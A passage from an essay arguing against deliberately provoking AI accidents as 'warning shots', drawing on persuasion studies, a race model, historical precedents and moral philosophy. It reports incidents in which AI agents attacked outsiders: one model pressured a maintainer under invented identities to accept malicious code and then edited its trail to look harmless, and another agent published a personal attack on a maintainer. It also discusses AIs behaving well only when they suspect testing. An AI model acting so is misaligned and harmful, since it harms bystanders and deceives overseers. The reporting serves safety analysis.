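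In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, who rated their beliefs about antibiotics and investment in education on a 15-point scale. After the attack, belief fell by an average of 1.40 points among students who had read weak arguments with replies, 2.40 points among those who had read only supporting arguments, and 2.22 points among those who had read nothing. The overall pattern matched the original study, but on antibiotics alone, belief did not fall significantly less among students who had read weak arguments with replies than among those who had read nothing.

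In Yampolskiy's comparison, the belief under attack is that AI is safe enough, a small accident is the weak argument against it, and a large accident is the strong one. The experiments suggest limits to this comparison. McGuire's participants read a detailed reply to the weak argument along with the argument itself. An accident would be more likely to build resistance if somebody persuasively explained it away, as Yampolskiy's remark about smoking does. Without such an explanation, a small accident could make people more worried.

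The other limit is that replies to one set of arguments may not protect a belief against new ones. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) gave 168 American students messages about four health beliefs. Strength of belief averaged 12.44 out of 15 without any attack and 9.94 after a strong attack alone. Students who had first read replies to the arguments used in the attack averaged 12.16. But when the attack used new arguments, students who had read only the replies averaged 9.96, about the same as those with no preparation. Those who had read supporting arguments as well as the replies averaged about 11.25.

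In many other experiments, resistance did carry over to arguments that people hadn't seen before, according to a review cited in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). The paper uses inoculation theory for the opposite purpose, proposing that people who experience AI failures for themselves would be harder for AI systems to mislead. So exposure to failures might make people more sceptical of AI or more relaxed about it, depending on what they are taught about the failures.

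If McGuire's result carried over to accidents, people who had learned to dismiss chatbot scandals might still be shocked by an AI system that shut down a city's power, but a long series of similar accidents would shock them less and less. That would count against the inspiring-disasters model, in which it takes dozens of disasters to have much effect and the last inspires people as much as the first. However, none of these experiments involved accidents, and few people believe in AI as firmly as they believe in brushing their teeth. Fridman, interviewing Yampolskiy, thought that the public's reaction would depend on how people died. He thought the public might accept some extra deaths from automated aircraft in exchange for the benefits, but not deaths in which a system seemed to have murdered someone.

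### A race in which the size of the disaster makes no difference

Even if an accident convinced everyone that the danger was real, competition might keep them going. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rival countries that are close to deploying AGI. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of controlling AGI, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is what a disaster would cost each country, I is the cost of deploying, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

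Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A disaster would hurt both countries equally, so the term (1 − π)D appears in both lines and cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that V is 40, π is one half, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. If D is 100, the leader can expect to lose 40 and the follower 50. If an accident leads both countries to raise their estimate of D to 200, the expected losses rise to 90 and 100, but leading is still better than following by 10. The paper concludes that a warning shot that changes only people's estimate of D would not slow the race.

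It could speed the race up if each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Leading then has the extra attraction of keeping the more dangerous system from being the one that decides everyone's fate. With S at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

πₛV − I + D(πₛ − πᵣ),

where πₛ is the chance that a country gives its own system of being safe and πᵣ is the chance it gives its rival's. Now D no longer cancels. In the example, a country that rates itself at 0.6 and its rival at 0.5 gains 24 by leading when D is 100, and 34 when D is 200. The more it fears a disaster, the more it wants to go first. A country that thought its rival's system was safer would react in the opposite way, but developers rarely believe this about each other.

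The result depends on what people learn from the accident. The paper treats a warning shot as news about how bad a disaster would be, but people might also learn that safe AGI is less likely than they had thought, which would lower π. In the first example, if both countries lowered their estimate of π from one half to one quarter, the leader's advantage would fall from 10 to zero. So under the model's formula, an accident that damaged confidence in the technology could slow the race, even though one that only made the stakes look higher would not.

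The model also compares leading with following, so it assumes that somebody will deploy. In the example, both countries would be better off if neither did. The paper describes a different model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which each country chooses whether to hold back before the race has started. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first, so an accident that raised estimates of that harm could help. But the paper argues that the real race has already begun. Which model fits better depends partly on trust, and the RAND model would be the better guide if rivals could still check whether the other was holding back.

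The model also assumes two players who care equally about every unit of gain or loss, suffer equally in a disaster and can expect almost nothing if they come second. The paper argues that adding more players would not change the main result, since D would still appear in every player's payoff. But if the player who came second could expect a reasonable share of the benefits, the pressure to go first would be much weaker.

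The paper says that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. One way is to impose a penalty on a developer that its rival does not share. Another is to guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example, either a penalty of 20 for failure or a guaranteed quarter of the prize for the loser would remove the leader's advantage. However, the model's players are sovereign countries, so they would need a treaty and some way to enforce it. The model shows why fear alone may not be enough, but it can't predict whether frightened governments would sign such a treaty.

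### Pandemics, weapons and cyberattacks

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot, which can be used to compare particular kinds of accident. The event must be likely, early enough for people to respond, sudden, unexpected and upsetting. People must also blame AI for it and react against AI development, and a policy must be ready to use. Having a policy ready is mostly up to campaigners, but accidents differ a great deal in how well they meet the other conditions.

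| Event | What would help it to change policy | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help | It would be sudden and terrifying | Investigators might never find AI's role, and AI would also help to develop treatments |
| AI in military command | Officers would see its power for themselves | Much of it is secret, it arrives gradually, and governments want to stay ahead |
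| Armed robots facing civilians | Anyone could understand the footage | People might blame the police or the manufacturer, or get used to it |
| Much better drone software written by AI | A sudden leap could alarm military planners | Planners might respond by buying more AI |
| A cyberattack on fuel or electricity | Everyone would notice the disruption, and AI often leaves traces | Governments might blame a foreign enemy or invest in AI for defence |

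Even a pandemic, which looks like the strongest case, might not bring AI regulation, because its origin could be hard to establish. Investigators still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Proving that an AI system had helped cause a pandemic would be harder, because the disease might show no sign of it, and the company that ran the system might have kept no records or might prefer not to look for them. If AI then helped to produce a vaccine, many people would remember it for helping to end the pandemic.

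The military cases mostly fail as warning shots because armies welcome the capabilities they demonstrate. The US armed forces have been developing the Maven system since 2017, and around 80,000 people now use it to analyse information and identify targets. In April 2026, Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, which got little attention outside the defence press. Supporters of robotic infantry argue that machines can be destroyed in place of soldiers. A public that accepted this argument would want its own army to have more of these machines.

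Cyberattacks are easier to attribute, and they show again that physical damage does not reliably predict political effect. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. This led to queues for petrol, and the White House soon became involved. An AI-assisted attack that caused similar queues would certainly get attention. But governments would probably respond by giving defenders better AI, and if the attack came from a hostile country during a crisis, people would mostly be angry at that country.

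In most of these cases, people use AI to do what they want. Rules against misuse would be a sensible response, but they would do little about a system that pursues its own goals. An accident that revealed such a system would fit the campaigners' argument much better.

### What preparation can change

People who are more hopeful accept much of this but conclude that the period before a warning shot is a good time to influence whether the response is good or bad. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* suggests deciding in advance how to respond to particular events, because after an accident people will be frightened and will have reasons to interpret it in whatever way suits them. A company that had publicly agreed to stop training if a model escaped its controls would find it harder to call the escape a minor bug.

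Some people in the industry already say their support for regulation depends on events. Amodei has said that much more significant action may eventually be necessary, but that this will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on knowing enough to write effective rules. Campaigners could ask such executives exactly what evidence would be enough, which would be more useful than hoping for an accident and would put nobody in danger.

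Preparation works best for an event that people can foresee, and Elmore is right that the actual event will probably be a surprise. Opponents can also prepare, but the historical cases still support preparing. Kefauver's bill and the rival oil-spill bills existed before the disasters that helped to pass them, and the earthquake specialists had proposals ready before the next earthquake.

Other optimists doubt that people have to die before governments will regulate AI. They argue that politicians can safely wait for a disaster before regulating most products, because the disaster would not kill them. Advanced AI might, and leaders who understood this would treat it more like a possible war. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, which suggests that officials can respond to a danger they haven't seen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those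 governments responded by trying to build the weapons before their rivals did.

Recent incidents have also changed the debate without killing anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 got people who had ignored earlier warnings to discuss loss of control as a practical problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow.

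The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face in the July incident. The incident may have prompted the bill, but the sponsors could also have been responding to the midterm elections or the rapid advances in AI capabilities during the same months. In any case, they acted without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

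None of the three is law, and they differ greatly in strength. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. After an accident, Congress could pass the weakest of the three just as easily as the strictest, or pay for a national programme to build safer AI faster than China. A supporter of the strictest proposal might still conclude from thalidomide that one accident would be enough to get it through, which is a reason to have the bill ready in case an accident happens but a poor reason to cause one.

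## Harm that grows, knowledge that spreads, and the danger of acting alone

Anyone who set out to cause a small AI accident would need a system that could do frightening harm but that other people could still stop. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo gave reasons to think such systems would be rare, and his reasons pose a particular problem for someone who has to choose one in advance.

### Too weak to frighten anyone, too strong to stop

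Kokotajlo thought that only a narrow range of AI systems would be strong enough to scare people but too weak to take over the world, and that a system in that range would probably wait until it was stronger. The exception would be a system with some reason to gamble, perhaps because it had little to gain by waiting. It might try to escape despite having only a 1% chance of success, get part of the way and fail. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like this happening at about 5%.

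People who replied to him thought the range was wider. One found the argument plausible if the system had to take over a country, but not if it only had to kill many people or scare those who heard about it. Plenty of people could do either of those without being able to take over a country. Another suggested that badly designed systems might defeat themselves, for instance by destroying the data centre they ran on. A system that cared only about the next hour would also have no reason to wait.

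Events since then have mostly supported the critics. Sydney threatened its users in 2023 but could not act on its threats. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. But the most informative case about keeping an accident small comes from a test designed to measure danger.

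### A safety test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. To see the most that the models could do, the testers had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces these to nine of the model's 43 runs. An OpenAI model took the other two.

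In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly available software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

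UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff shut everything down within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. They wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Nobody had wanted to hurt outsiders. The testers had not told the models to leave other people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need telling. In some runs, mistakes in the set-up also led the model to believe that it could not solve the task legitimately, but in other runs it had everything it needed and did the same thing. UK AISI had decided that internet access was an acceptable risk when models were weaker, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Somebody planning a small accident could easily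 make the same mistake, because their knowledge of how AI systems fail would come from older systems.

They couldn't rely on the system to hold back either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the summary that the model keeps of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would do harm and was not allowed, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

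Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the researchers asked the question, and a developer would normally put such instructions in the prompt, not bury them in a summary. Even so, someone who questioned a model before using it in an accident could get sensible answers that told them little about what it would do.

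UK AISI found out within days, but discovery can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not discover one of these incidents, from January 2026, until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

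These cases suggest that Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about the lower end of the range. For several years, systems have been able to alarm people and still fail. But none of the systems in these incidents is known to have tried to take over the world, so his claim about failed takeovers is untested. Some evidence does support his idea that more capable systems will wait. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in the replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that they were testing its alignment. If later models behave well mainly when they think someone is watching, visible failures will become rarer without the systems becoming safer.

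A wide range would also be little use to a saboteur who didn't know its upper limit, which depends on the victims as well as the system. With a more trusting maintainer, the same model might have got its code accepted, putting the program's users at risk too.

### The Morris worm

A program can escape its author's control without being intelligent. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. According to the appeals court in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor computer network security was. He meant the program to spread widely without anyone noticing, and designed it to use little of each computer's processing time.

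Morris had included a limit on repeat copies, but he weakened it because he feared administrators would use it to keep the worm out. He badly underestimated how fast copies would pile up on the same machines. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message got through too late to help.

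Nobody knows exactly how much damage the Morris worm did. The usual figure is 6,000 infected computers. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that someone got this number by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. Clifford Stoll, who helped to fight the worm, counted about 2,000 in the first 15 hours. The US General Accounting Office put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

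In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage. The court disagreed, ruling that it was enough under the law that he had meant to get into other people's computers without permission.

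The worm also did some good. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to later incidents, and other countries then built similar teams. The worm is about as strong a precedent as a defender of provoked accidents could find, because it is not known to have killed anybody, even the highest estimate of its cost was bearable, and CERT lasted.

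The Morris worm is still a poor model for a deliberate AI accident. Morris did not intend any damage, but the worm caused it anyway. The response it helped bring about made the internet easier to repair, whereas people who want a warning shot from AI usually want governments to stop or slow something profitable. Morris's planning also had little to do with limiting the harm. The internet was small, and the worm had no instructions to destroy anything and could not change its approach when people blocked it. Mythos 5 could change its approach, and after people became suspicious of its code, it considered continuing under a new identity.

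A small mistake about how fast something grows can also become a very large mistake about its size. Suppose someone expects a harmful program to double in number every two hours, but it doubles every hour. After 12 hours there would be 4,096 copies for each one released, instead of the expected 64.

### What an accident teaches other people

Officials also worried about what people might learn from the worm. About a week after its release, the New York Times reported that the National Computer Security Center, a part of the National Security Agency, had asked researchers at Purdue University to remove their description of how the worm worked from the university's computers. Some computer scientists wanted to publish everything so that administrators could fix the flaws, while others feared imitators.

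The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of problem in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom described many types, and *types of information hazards*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his definitions. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already available.

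A provoked AI accident could spread dangerous technology and knowledge. Whoever caused it would need a dangerous system, and would have to build one if none existed. Anyone who followed Chessen's proposal to build a dangerous AI as a warning would have something that other people could steal or copy. The accident would also show that such a system works, which would help others decide whether to spend money on building one. News coverage would give the idea to people who had never thought of using AI in that way.

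The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 is a clear case of an idea hazard, because it proved to every government that an atomic bomb was possible. Stalin's spies had already told him a good deal about the American project, but he did not set up a special committee to advance the Soviet programme until two weeks after the bombing.

The person who caused an AI accident would have little say over which details came out. The accident would change policy only if it were publicized and investigators explained convincingly how an AI system did the damage. That explanation may also help imitators.

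Scientists and officials had much the same argument in 2011 over H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Some experts doubted that it could evolve to spread easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin led separate teams that altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to find out whether the danger was real and to help health officials recognise worrying changes in wild viruses. Their critics thought they had created the danger they were warning about, since the new virus could escape from a laboratory and others could use the papers to make it.

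In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. The next month, flu researchers paused the experiments for 60 days, then extended the pause to about a year. In March 2012 the board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the papers. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers came out in full that summer.

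Leaving out the details would have dealt with the data hazard at most. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so other scientists already knew it was possible, and everyone else learned this from the row over publication. The flu researchers had several advantages over someone planning an AI accident. They worked in high-security laboratories, infected only ferrets, and made their work public, so others could challenge it. Even so, many scientists thought the experiments weren't worth the risk.

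Secrecy does harm too. Bostrom begins by acknowledging that people generally presume in favour of knowledge and of spreading it. They have good reason to, because people can't fix a flaw they haven't heard of. UK AISI published its incident so that other testers could learn from it. If Anthropic had discovered and published its January incident straight away, UK AISI might have rechecked its own internet access before July. Secrecy also leaves the decision about whether to publish with the people who made the mistake, who have a strong incentive to label information hazardous when it is only embarrassing.

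Investigators can often tell some people before they tell the public. UK AISI warned GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted the other affected parties before publishing. For the later investigation, UK AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group versions without the sensitive parts. Someone who had secretly caused an accident could not warn the people who would have to contain it without giving themselves away.

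### War and hostile races

An accident can also do most of its damage through how governments react to each other. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, made an early version of this argument in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). He thought disasters that kill many people but leave most of humanity alive would make war more likely, and that war would make countries build AGI faster and less carefully.

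Tomasik based the second claim on nuclear weapons, which countries have always developed because of international conflict. The United States built the first bomb during the Second World War, in a project that employed more than 130,000 people. India began its programme after fighting China, and Pakistan began its own after losing to India in 1971. War brings public money for new technology and makes countries willing to take risks to get it first. It also makes enemies of the countries that would have to agree on any limits. Tomasik thought a race for AGI could make the future worse by far more than cooperation could make it better.

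Tomasik added that today's politics are fairly peaceful and democratic by historical standards, so a great disruption would put a good position at risk. He was tentative about all this, and in 2015 he partly changed his mind. He gives special weight to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. He became less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering, because some might cause extinction rather than just conflict, and he stopped supporting work on extinction risks other than AI. Few readers will share the values behind this change, and it doesn't affect his point about war and races.

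A small AI accident would not break up a society as a pandemic or a nuclear war might, so Tomasik's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But even a small accident can start a conflict if people blame the wrong country. In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 people. A naval inquiry concluded that a mine had caused it. Many Americans blamed Spain, which ruled Cuba, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover found that the most likely cause was a fire in the ship's coal store. The United States and Spain had other quarrels and might have fought anyway, but the explosion made it much easier to win support for war.

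If someone secretly caused an AI system to cut off a city's electricity, the outage would look a lot like a foreign cyberattack. Only the saboteur would know otherwise, having hidden the evidence. If two nuclear powers began to threaten each other over the outage, the saboteur could confess, which would discredit real warnings about AI, or keep quiet and hope the conflict didn't escalate.

Frightening events sometimes bring rivals together, but an accident with a hidden cause gives governments much less to agree about. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both governments knew who had put the missiles in Cuba, and they had frightened each other badly enough to see what they had in common.

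### The unilateralist's curse

Someone might weigh all these dangers honestly and still conclude that causing an accident would do more good than harm. But many other people could be weighing the same question, and the accident happens if even one of them goes ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if everyone involved cares only about the common good but acts on their own judgement, an action that any one of them can take will happen more often than it should.

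Suppose that causing an accident is truly worth −1, in whatever units we use to measure good and harm. Each person forms an estimate of its value:

estimate = −1 + error

The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nobody is biased and the typical error is about as large as the harm itself. A person acts if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and has about a 16% chance of happening.

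Now suppose that ten people decide independently, each with an 84% chance of correctly choosing not to act. The chance that all ten do so is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18%, which leaves an 82% chance that at least one of them causes the accident. The figure is 29% with two people, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. The risk rises because there are more chances for somebody to make a large mistake in favor of acting, even though each person is as careful and kind as before.

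People who want a warning shot mostly don't think independently, because they read the same forums and tend to trust the same forecasts. If their errors have a correlation of one half, the chance that at least one of the ten people acts falls from 82% to about 54%, which is still more than three times the risk with one person. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, since five friends who all think an accident would help may all be making the same mistake.

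*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a better-known problem, the winner's curse. The winner of an auction is the bidder who valued the item most, and so may have paid too much. Similarly, the person who provokes an accident will usually be the one with the most optimistic view of what it would achieve.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in these situations. They describe three ways to apply it. The simplest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts.

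If they can't talk, each can still correct for the curse by treating other people's restraint as evidence. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and errors are as before. If you judge it to be good, there is an 84% chance you are right. If you then learn that one other person looked at it independently and judged it to be bad, the chance falls to 50%. If a second person did the same, it falls to 16%. This works only if the others considered the question. Most people have never thought about causing an AI accident, and many of those who have would refuse on moral grounds without estimating its value.

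The remaining method is to defer to the group even when one still disagrees after hearing the arguments, for instance by accepting a majority vote or leaving the matter to an institution. The table shows how this would work for ten people who make independent errors of the same size.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act (−1) happens | Chance that a beneficial act (+1) happens |
|---|---|---|
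| One person | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of ten people | 82% | Almost 100% |
| A majority of ten people | 0.2% | 99% |

Under these assumptions, requiring a majority prevents nearly all the harmful acts while still allowing almost all the good ones. Real groups do worse because their members make the same mistakes and often have interests of their own.

Deferring to the group has a downside when the group is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the three philosophers admit history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what we now call progress began with people who acted against the views of almost everyone around them, such as whistleblowers and scientists who published unwelcome results.

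The objection to deferring to the group is much stronger for speech than for sabotage. Other people can answer a dissident's bad argument, and they lose little by hearing it, but nobody can take back a provoked accident once it has spread. Deferring to the group would also clearly rule out provoking an AI accident, since hardly anybody thinks it is a good idea.

The same arithmetic may help explain why acting alone is tempting. If a treaty to restrict AI needs ten governments to agree, and each has an 84% chance of recognising that it is worth signing, the chance that all ten will sign is only about 18%. A campaigner who has watched one stubborn government block a good treaty may feel that consultation is a waste of time. It would be better to design treaties that can take effect before every government has joined, as many already can. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force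 in 1970 without China or France, which both joined in 1992.

Even the mildest of the three remedies, talking the plan over with everyone who could do the same thing, is hard to use for a provoked accident because the plan depends on secrecy. Consulting the people it might hurt would be harder still. A saboteur could instead consult a few trusted friends, but they would probably have been chosen because they think like the saboteur, and the people most likely to spot a mistake in the plan would be the ones who might report it.

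## Objections from rights, consent and intention

Suppose a saboteur ignores all these dangers and gets lucky. An AI system that manages drugs for a group of hospitals fails, 200 patients die, nobody discovers the sabotage, and within a year governments sign a treaty that prevents human extinction. No war follows, and no copy of the system escapes. Most people would still think the saboteur had wronged the 200 patients. Philosophers explain this wrong in several ways and disagree about whether saving humanity would outweigh it.

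### Deaths as a means

One explanation is that the saboteur used the patients. The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good can be permissible even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Many people condemn the first bomber but accept what the second does.

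A traditional version of the doctrine of double effect has four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not want the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be large enough to make up for the bad. Modern defenders usually add that the agent must try to keep the harm small.

A provoked accident fails the test because its bad effect causes the good one. Governments sign the treaty because the patients died. By contrast, a company that sells an AI system for reading medical scans expects it to miss some cancers but find more than doctors do. The company gains nothing from the missed cancers and would prefer that there were none. Its release can pass the test if the benefits are large enough and the company has worked hard to reduce errors. Good intentions aren't enough, though. The UK testers whose models attacked real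 people in July 2026 didn't want anyone harmed, but they could have done more to reduce the risk.

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes a judge who resembles the saboteur more than either bomber does, because he too needs both a victim and a false story. Rioters will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compares him with the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five people towards one. If that one person survived by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver wouldn't get out and kill him. But if the hanging failed, the judge would have to kill the innocent man some other way. A saboteur whose accident hurt nobody would likewise have a reason to arrange another.

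Foot also compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers wanted people to die, but Foot considers both groups murderers and says that defenders of double effect can agree. A company that knowingly sells a deadly AI product to make money is like the merchants, and can't excuse itself by saying that it never wanted an accident.

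The saboteur might object that he didn't need anyone to die. He only needed people to believe that AI was dangerous, and the plan would still have worked if the patients had all recovered after the news came out. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Foot mocks this kind of excuse by imagining cave explorers who dynamite a fat man blocking their way out and then say they only meant to blow him into small pieces. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine deals with the saboteur more easily. It applies to anyone who deliberately involves victims in something because their involvement will serve his purpose, as the saboteur did. Quinn thought such an act needed a larger benefit to justify it, not that it was always wrong.

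Other critics, including T. M. Scanlon, think we can judge from someone's intentions how well they reasoned, but not whether the act was permissible. If two companies released identical scan readers with identical warnings, and one chief executive secretly hoped the errors would cause a scandal, it would be strange to tell the patients that only one of the releases wronged them. The critics seem right if the companies differ only in intention, but the executive who hopes for a scandal will probably be slower to fix a fault. Outsiders should also be careful about claiming to know what a company intended, because psychologists have found that people are quicker to call a harm intentional when they already disapprove of it.

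### Thomson's loop

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, suggests a way to tell whether an agent is using a person, which is to ask whether the agent could still achieve his aim if that person vanished just before he acted. A surgeon who wants to cut up a healthy young man and give his organs to five patients could not save them if the young man vanished, but a bystander who wants to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track with one person could still save the five if the one vanished. By this test, the saboteur uses his victims as the surgeon does, because his plan needs them to be harmed.

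Thomson then makes the side track loop back towards the five. Diverting the trolley now saves them only because it hits the one man, whose body is large enough to stop it before it reaches them from the other direction. Yet it's hard to believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and Thomson concludes that the bystander may still divert the trolley. If so, it can sometimes be permissible to use a person as a means, and double effect can't fully explain why the surgeon must not operate. Not everyone accepts this, and Thomson herself argued in 2008 that a bystander should not divert the trolley even in the ordinary case.

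The loop still doesn't help the saboteur much. Thomson explained in 1985 that the bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, and violates no one's rights in redirecting it. The saboteur creates a new threat. He is more like the staff in another of Foot's examples, who could save five patients by making a gas, but only by releasing lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient they can't move. They wouldn't be using the sixth patient, because his death would be no use to them, but Foot and Thomson both think making the gas would be wrong. A provoked accident would therefore be hard to justify even if its deaths were only a side effect.

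Foot distinguished the duty not to injure people from the weaker duty to help them, and concluded that this distinction explains most of our judgements better than double effect does. But she thought intention could affect which duty applies. Suppose we decide not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need bodies. We are only letting him die, but Foot suggests that people would see this as a breach of the stricter duty not to injure. An advocate who keeps quiet about a dangerous fault because deaths would help the campaign is in much the same position.

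### Consent

Thomson thought the bystander might wrong the man on the side track even if diverting the trolley was permissible, because the man never volunteered his life and the bystander made that choice for him. The hospital patients didn't volunteer either.

Doctors sometimes harm people deliberately to prevent a larger harm. In 2021, researchers in London exposed 36 healthy young volunteers to the virus that causes COVID-19 to study the infection from its first hours. The volunteers knew what would happen, an ethics committee had approved the plan, and doctors monitored them in hospital. Without the volunteers' consent, the experiment would have been a crime.

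Controlled burns are a closer comparison, because foresters light small fires to prevent large ones and can't get every neighbour's consent. Public authority partly substitutes for that consent. An agency that answers to elected officials plans the burn openly and must deal with the consequences. In 2022 two burns by the US Forest Service escaped and merged into the largest wildfire in New Mexico's recorded history. Official approval didn't make the burns safe, but residents knew who was responsible, and Congress set aside billions of dollars to compensate them. Nobody can compensate the people an accident kills, and a saboteur can't openly compensate the survivors without confessing.

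A defender of provoked accidents could answer that people would have agreed if asked early enough. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people at random and cut the risk of human extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Each of the 8 billion people alive would face a 1 in 8 million chance of dying in the accident, but their chance of dying in an extinction catastrophe would fall by 1 in 2,000. Everyone would therefore have a selfish reason to accept.

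In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a similar bargain, a lottery to choose healthy people to kill so that their organs could save two or more others. It would improve everyone's chance of a long life, but very few people would want to live under it. Perhaps refusing is irrational, or perhaps a good bet that nobody has actually accepted doesn't give anyone permission to kill. In the AI case, the victims also wouldn't be a random sample, since a failure in a hospital, for example, mainly hurts people who are already ill. And anyone who thought extinction from AI was very unlikely would reject the figures.

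A person who accepts a chatbot's terms of service may have agreed to put up with its mistakes, but not to a mistake that somebody arranged or left in place as a lesson to governments. Thomson similarly doubted that track workers agree to be run over just by taking a dangerous job. People who never used the chatbot haven't accepted its terms at all.

### The comparison with terrorism

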